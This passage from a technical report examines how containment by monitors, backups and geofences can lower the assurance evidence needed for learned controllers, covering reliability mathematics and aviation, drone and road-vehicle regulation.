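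Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid estimating how the beliefs are related. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that q is below 10⁻². If both claims are true, the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁷, the product of the two bounds. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most 5% + 5%, or 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident in the 10⁻⁷ figure.

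However, this doesn't tell the assessor how likely the system is to fail on the next demand. In the worst case, the two 5% doubts coincide, and the chance of failure could be about 5%, because the main controller would always fail when the container is imperfect. If the assessor is also certain that p is no more than 10⁻³ and q no more than 10⁻¹, the worst case falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (Littlewood and Povyakalo give 10⁻⁵ because of an arithmetic slip.) Ruling out high values of p and q completely therefore matters far more than holding a strong claim with 95% confidence.

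Some assessors multiply deliberately pessimistic figures and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence between them. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that this is safe for p and q when each figure exceeds the assessor's average estimate by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The rule doesn't apply to two ordinary failure probabilities, because the failures themselves can also coincide on hard demands.

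### Almost perfect containers

Perfection is a very strong claim, and testing does little to support it. A container that fails once in a billion demands will almost certainly pass a million tests, just as a perfect one would. Zhao and colleagues therefore define a quasi-perfect component as one whose probability of failure on demand is no more than a small number, ε. If q is now the probability that the container is not quasi-perfect, then

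P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − q) + p × q.

The first term is new because even a quasi-perfect container may fail, perhaps on exactly the demands that defeat the main controller.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the gain with made-up figures for a container developed by a very good process. They assume 95% confidence that at least 90% of the programs this process might produce would be perfect, and set ε at one in a million. Like conservative Bayesian inference, the method uses the worst case that these beliefs allow. The table shows the resulting upper limits.

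| Tests without failure | Probability of not being perfect | Probability of not being quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.00013% |

The advantage appears only when the number of tests exceeds about 1/ε. The choice of ε also limits what the assessor can claim. A reactor protection system that faces 100 demands in its lifetime has a 99% chance of surviving them all if ε is 10⁻⁴. But if the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, adding a container with that ε doesn't improve the limit.

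### Putting a number on imperfection

The most serious practical objection is that nobody knows how to measure q. In principle, q is the share of imperfect programs among all those that similar teams could have written for the same task with the same methods. To show by counting that this share is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 comparable containers in which no fault was ever found. No such record exists. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, only six of the 27 programs never failed in testing, though students wrote all 27 and had not tried to prove them correct.

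Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that no one has experience assessing such probabilities. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, formally verified component, but this range is an expert judgement, not a measurement. A single discovered fault invalidates the claim, and they say developers must then replace the whole component.

Flight software shows how uncertain the numbers are. *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* notes that a program's failure rate is at most its probability of imperfection times its failure rate if imperfect. Software that fails less than once in a billion hours might have a probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹. But if the true failure rate is nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour, as some incidents suggest, the development process may reduce the probability of imperfection only to 10⁻⁴, and extensive testing may reduce the failure rate if imperfect to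 10⁻³. Rushby, who wrote the paper, doesn't know which explanation is right.

A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' work asked whether assessors who face legal consequences would be any more willing to state a few limits than a complete distribution. The researchers replied that stating a few limits is still difficult but much easier than stating a complete distribution, and that an assessor who cannot justify even these limits should not make the claim.

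Modest values of q, the probability of imperfection, are easier to defend and still useful. Nuclear regulators have relied on random testing to show that protection software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Rushby suggests that verification could plausibly justify putting the probability of imperfection at one in ten. To support the same overall rate, testing would then only have to show a failure rate of one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 tests.

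### Which parts need the most evidence

Aviation engineers usually handle this trade-off with software levels instead of probabilities. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how the arrangement of a system's parts changes the level each part needs. The table shows possible allocations for a Level A function performed by a learned controller.

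| Arrangement | Learned controller | Other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | A | None |
| Monitor that can disconnect the controller | C | Monitor at A |
| Backup that takes over when the controller reports its own failure | C | Backup at A |
| Monitor and backup, as in run-time assurance | C | Both at A |
| Conventional software for inputs the network handles badly | A | All at A |

The last arrangement gets no reduction because each part handles some of the inputs alone. Fenn and colleagues give the example of a version of ACAS Xu that combines networks with a stored table.

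Littlewood and Rushby think their result could help justify rules that combine a Level C controller with a Level A monitor. The tolerable failure rates for these levels are about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the monitor's probability of imperfection would need to be 10⁻⁴. That is the most optimistic value they consider credible, and it leaves almost no allowance for failures of shared sensors.

For learned controllers, the 10⁻⁵ is also in doubt. Fenn and colleagues report that there is no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of machine-learning components. They list three conditions for using run-time assurance in a Level A function:

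- The learned controller must reach at least Level C.
- The monitor must correctly detect every type of failure of the learned controller in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned controller may cause the monitor to fail.

They think engineers can in principle meet the third condition by isolating the two parts, but are unsure whether anyone can meet the first two. Designers can claim the reduction only once. If a monitor elsewhere in the aircraft has already lowered a function from Level A to Level C, adding another monitor inside that function doesn't lower the requirement again.

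The boundary between the parts also matters. Suppose the cart's software cleans up each camera image before passing it to both the network and the monitor. The cleaning software then needs the monitor's level of assurance, because an error there could hide the crate from both.

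## What aviation and road authorities accept

An authority can accept containment in place of evidence about a learned controller, accept less evidence because of containment, or require both. Containment can at most reduce the evidence required for airliners, but it can replace most of it for drones flown over nearly empty land. Regulators of driverless cars ask the manufacturer to argue that the whole car is safe enough, and prescribe neither proof nor containment.

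### Credit for proof

In aviation software, a proof earns credit mainly by replacing tests. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, sets the conditions, and the FAA accepts it along with DO-178C itself. An applicant may use formal analysis to meet objectives that would otherwise need reviews or tests, provided that:

- the notation has a precise mathematical meaning;
- the method is sound, so it never confirms a property that may be false;
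- the applicant states and justifies every assumption.

When proofs replace tests, test coverage is no longer a meaningful measure. Under DO-333, the applicant must instead show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, that data flows only where it should, and that all the code has a purpose. The applicant must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about code can miss faults in how the code and hardware interact. Airbus had replaced tests of individual routines with proofs for some A380 software before DO-333 existed.

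In practice, DO-333 makes proof more useful for certifying a container than for certifying the network inside it. Engineers can write down everything the warehouse cart's braking rule has to do and prove that the monitor's code does it. They can't do this for the cart's network, because nobody can list all its requirements or trace its weights to them.

### The American position

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. For fixed networks, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate. These require a system to perform its intended function and its designers to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. But the FAA calls the detailed guidance on software and complex hardware "not adequate to address learned AI implementations". It treats networks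 that keep learning as a research topic that may need new regulations.

The FAA also lists run-time assurance as a research topic. The roadmap describes it as monitoring an output and keeping it below a preset threshold, which is narrower than Simplex, and says the idea "may be extendable" to learned systems. The FAA wants three questions answered.

1. *Was the evaluation model designed correctly?* For the cart, this means asking whether the braking equation matches the real brakes and floor.
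2. *If the backup can guarantee safe performance, why isn't it the primary system?* The cart has an easy answer, since a controller that only brakes never delivers anything. The question is much harder for an applicant whose conventional backup can land the aircraft by itself. That applicant has to explain what the network adds that justifies the extra risk.
3. *How confident can anyone be in the backup's guarantee?* This is the problem of estimating the container's probability of imperfection, for which no agreed method exists.

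These questions are reasonable, but an applicant cannot tell from them how much credit a good answer would earn. For now, the FAA and each applicant agree on the evidence project by project. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

The FAA already accepts less evidence where a crash would do less harm. For small uncrewed aircraft, it says design assurance Level D may be appropriate, instead of an airliner's Level A, even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control.

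Nagarajan and colleagues, who include an FAA software specialist, are more positive about run-time assurance. They present it as a certification strategy for functions that conventional methods may be unable to certify. Drawing on earlier work on autopilots for light aircraft, they add that a developer can claim partial credit for assurance work already done on the main controller, rather than treating it as a complete black box. A network that reaches Level C inside a Level A container would then count for more than an unexamined one.

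The FAA and NASA are also exploring a more general route, the Overarching Properties. An applicant argues that a product has three of them:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is what people actually want.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the definition doesn't call for does no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity, the requirement that unneeded parts of a system have no unacceptable effect, the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can find and delete ordinary code that no requirement calls for, but they cannot identify the unneeded parts of a neural network. Containment seems most useful here, because a monitor can limit the harm from unwanted behaviour even when engineers cannot find its cause.

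In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a hypothetical Level A system. After touchdown, networks use images from a camera on the nose and one on each wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line, and the autopilot steers it back. They assessed failures of the network, the perception subsystem around it and the whole system, and set requirements for each, including one on the flight management system that receives the result. An earlier version of their argument covered only a Level D system, whose failure would have minor consequences.

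The FAA sponsored this research, but the report is not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues conclude that the approach is promising and needs further work. Such an argument could give a monitor credit for the hazards it covers, although each premise would still need evidence.

### The European scheme

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in writing down a scheme for AI. Its 2024 concept paper, for systems that assist people or work with them, has four building blocks: an initial analysis of the system and its risks, assurance of the AI, human factors, and safety risk mitigation. Assurance of the AI includes "learning assurance", or evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the trained model handles new situations.

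Containment belongs mainly in the risk-mitigation block. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, says in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that the block allows for "the difficulty in some cases of fulfilling the learning assurance and/or explainability provisions". An applicant first does what is possible under the other blocks, then assesses the remaining risk and adds protection if it is too high. One obvious option is a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects a bad output. An applicant can therefore use containment to make up for a shortfall in the evidence about the network, but not to replace that evidence entirely.

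EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the requirements to each system's effect on safety. The framework includes risk mitigation and human oversight. 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a drone website's summary, describes a risk-assessment rule with five hazard classes, from deaths to no impact. The class helps determine the level of assurance, and the rule also calls for continuous monitoring and mitigation.

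EASA's proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, so it doesn't cover a drone that flies without supervision. It is also not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

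"Monitoring" has two meanings in these documents. The cart's monitor checks each decision and can brake within a tenth of a second. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also recommends asking how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This slower monitoring is useful because it might reveal that a scratched lens has made the cart fail to detect more crates over several weeks, but it cannot stop the cart from hitting a crate.

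The same paper contains EASA's clearest statement that checking can replace assurance. A tool whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need to be qualified. However, this applies to tools that approved organisations use, such as software that drafts a document for an engineer to check. Sha's checked sorting program would meet that condition, but the cart's monitor would not, because it checks only that the cart can still stop.

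### Systems with nobody watching

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA published in June 2026, addresses unsupervised systems. EASA (2026) says it covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent, and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning. Comments closed on 12 August. Like the earlier issues, Proposed Issue 03 is not binding.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online essay about the paper's opening chapters, describes two substitutes for having a person present. Under remote oversight, someone intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the system in place of a person.

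Delegated oversight closely resembles run-time assurance, but it replaces the human supervisor instead of the evidence about the network. It may also be much harder to build than the cart's monitor, whose braking rule has to recognise only one danger. A good human supervisor notices dangers that nobody listed, and if EASA expects the oversight system to do the same, its designers will find it as hard to specify as the main controller was.

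According to the essay, EASA could also lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not go below a set floor. A system like Auto GCAS might qualify, but the reduction is for lives saved by the AI system, so a container would not qualify simply by making a risky network less risky.

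According to the essay, EASA accepts that no one can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims for bounded, managed uncertainty. The agency agrees in principle with the argument for containment that complete correctness is unattainable, but it has not concluded that the network can go unexamined.

### The machine-learning standard

The evidence about the network itself may eventually come from a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards organisations that are writing it, sets out three limits on the first issue:

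- The network must not change after training.
- Its developers must have trained it by supervised learning, which means on examples with known correct answers.
- It must need no more than Level C.

The supervised-learning condition rules out controllers trained by reinforcement learning, such as those that flew the X-62A in mock dogfights. A later issue is meant to cover them.

The draft standard's Level C limit makes containment more important because the limit applies to the part containing the network, after engineers have analysed the whole system. The Level C controller in Fenn and colleagues' monitor-and-backup arrangement could qualify if it met the other conditions, but the same network working alone at Level A could not. Containment in this arrangement reduces the required evidence from Level A to Level C, though the network still has to meet every Level C objective.

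The standard is late. The first ballot in spring 2025 received about 1,800 comments, and the organisations then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The group plans a report on reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

### Whether containment deserves more credit

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, asks regulators in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* to judge AI by its role in the overall system "rather than by regulating the model itself". It also says AI should face no stricter safety requirements than conventional technology with the same risk. The association would therefore treat a contained network and a conventional autopilot alike if their failures would do equal harm. This conflicts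 with a scheme that starts from how much authority the AI has.

The association has a good case when a monitor covers a hazard completely. But regulators still need to know something about how the network behaves, because that determines how often the monitor intervenes, and interventions such as emergency landings have their own risks.

Fenn and colleagues, however, doubt that a monitor can catch every type of failure. If they are right, even the step from A to C may be too generous for some networks.

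A manufacturer may also have to satisfy two authorities that give different amounts of credit for the same container. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but "presently different". It recommends formally harmonising them or, where that isn't possible, finding practical ways for the two to coexist.

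### Containing the whole flight

Drone regulators give containment much more credit, because a drone with nobody on board can crash in an empty field without hurting anyone. European operators can apply for permission using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. Version 2.5, published in 2024, has ten steps:

1. Describe the operation.
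2. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
3. Lower the class if the operator can reduce the danger, for instance by flying when most people are indoors.
4. Find the risk of meeting other aircraft.
5. Lower that risk by choosing a better place or time.
6. Determine what the drone must do to avoid any aircraft it still meets.
7. Combine the ground and air risks into an assurance level from I to VI.
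8. Determine how reliably the drone must stay inside its permitted volume.
9. Look up the safety objectives for the assurance level, which cover design, maintenance, training and procedures.
10. Assemble the evidence.

Each assurance level corresponds to a tolerable rate of losing control. The table shows the results for a drone between 8 and 20 metres across, with little other air traffic and no measures to reduce the ground risk.

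| People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Tolerable losses of control per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 5 | IV | 10⁻⁴ |
| Fewer than 50 | 6 | V | 10⁻⁵ |
| Fewer than 500 | 7 | VI | 10⁻⁶ |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 8 | Outside SORA | Needs full certification |

Each tenfold drop in population allows a tenfold rise in the failure rate. SORA aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours, and a drone that crashes where few people live will usually hit no one. Even the strictest rate in the table is a thousand times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition.

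This works only if the drone stays over the area the operator assessed. SORA surrounds the planned route with a contingency volume, where the drone can correct small deviations. The route and the contingency volume together make up the operational volume. If the drone leaves the operational volume, the flight must end at once, and the drone should come down in a strip of ground called the ground risk buffer.

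Containment has three levels: low, medium and high. At the low level, the applicant must show either that the drone would leave the operational volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or that no single failure likely to occur during the drone's life would make it leave. At the medium and high levels, the limit is once in 10,000 hours, no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer, and developers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could do so. In SORA, a high level generally also means that an independent party has checked the evidence.

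The level of containment SORA requires depends on the drone's size, its assurance level and how many people live nearby. A drone with a higher assurance level can sometimes use weaker containment, because it should lose control less often. Operators therefore have some choice between making the aircraft more reliable and making its containment more reliable.

### The geofence of a cargo drone

The German Aerospace Center designed ALAADy, its study of cargo drones, around this trade. The drones were to carry about a tonne of freight at low altitude over thinly populated land. The monitor ends a flight at a geofence, a boundary stored in software.

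The boundary has to be far enough from the nearest village that a drone shut down after crossing it lands before reaching the village. Suppose a drone is flying 150 metres above the ground at 200 kilometres per hour, or about 56 metres per second. The monitor takes one second to detect the crossing and shut down the drone, which travels 56 metres in that time. The drone then takes about 5.5 seconds to fall and, without air resistance, travels another 307 metres, so it lands about 360 metres beyond the boundary.

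SORA's simplest rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's height, here 150 metres. That is too narrow for a drone this fast unless something slows it down. Stopping the engine alone could let it glide far past the buffer, because an aircraft that glides eight metres for every metre of height would travel 1,200 metres. The monitor must also force a steep descent, for example with a parachute, though wind can carry it sideways. One of the ALAADy designs was a gyrocopter, whose unpowered rotor lets it descend steeply with the engine off.

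Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the same kind of monitor can enforce other limits that a risk assessment relies on, such as the drone's altitude, speed and flying time. If the assessment is based on a maximum speed of 200 kilometres per hour, a monitor that prevents higher speeds also helps keep the buffer wide enough.

As with other containers, a single sensor fault can defeat both the drone's controller and its monitor if they share that sensor. A faulty satellite receiver could steer the drone off course while supplying the monitor with positions that are on course. Giving the monitor a separate position sensor would probably improve safety more than a better proof of the geofence software.

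Authorities can accept keeping a drone inside a permitted volume in place of proof that its autopilot navigates correctly. Containment does not ensure that the drone will deliver its cargo or avoid a light aircraft inside that volume, so SORA assesses air risk separately. Cars can seldom use this method because a street has no empty strip beside it where a crash would be harmless.

### Safety cases for driverless cars

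UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard lists hazards and weaknesses that the argument must address, but does not require a particular crash rate or number of test miles. An independent assessor checks the argument.

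Suppose a developer claims that its driverless car avoids pedestrians because a monitor brakes whenever the learned driver fails to. The safety case would have to break this down into smaller claims: that the monitor detects pedestrians in the rain, that it brakes in time, that it rarely brakes for nothing, and that it doesn't share the learned driver's blind spots. Each claim needs evidence, such as a proof for the braking code and road data for pedestrian detection.

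The developer must also choose measurements that would show, after release, whether a claim in the safety case is false. If the case assumes at most one late intervention per million miles and the fleet records five, the developer has to revise the argument or the car. UL 4600 therefore lets the developer substitute containment for evidence about the learned driver as far as the argument can justify it. The weakness is that there is no fixed threshold, so an assessor who is too easily persuaded could accept an unsafe car.

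UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation also requires a recovery action. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must slow the car to a stop.

The original version, for speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, also defined which collisions are preventable when a slower car cuts in. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

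time to collision > u/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where u is the closing speed in metres per second. This is a braking rule like the cart's, with a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, the limit is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. The car covers 4.2 metres of the gap while reacting and 12 while braking. The regulation thus demands a bounded guarantee, but the manufacturer supports it with tests and an audit and doesn't have to prove it for every case.

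A broader UN regulation, still a proposal in February 2026, would cover automated driving in general. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American car-industry group, commented on it that month, and the UN's vehicle-regulation forum planned to vote on it in June. The proposal has two versions, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

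In place of proof, the draft requires an audited safety management system within the company, a safety case, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer may use a monitor and backup to meet that benchmark, but doing so does not reduce the evidence it must provide by any fixed amount. If a monitor stopped a car unnecessarily and the car blocked an ambulance, the incident would count against the manufacturer even if the monitor worked as designed.
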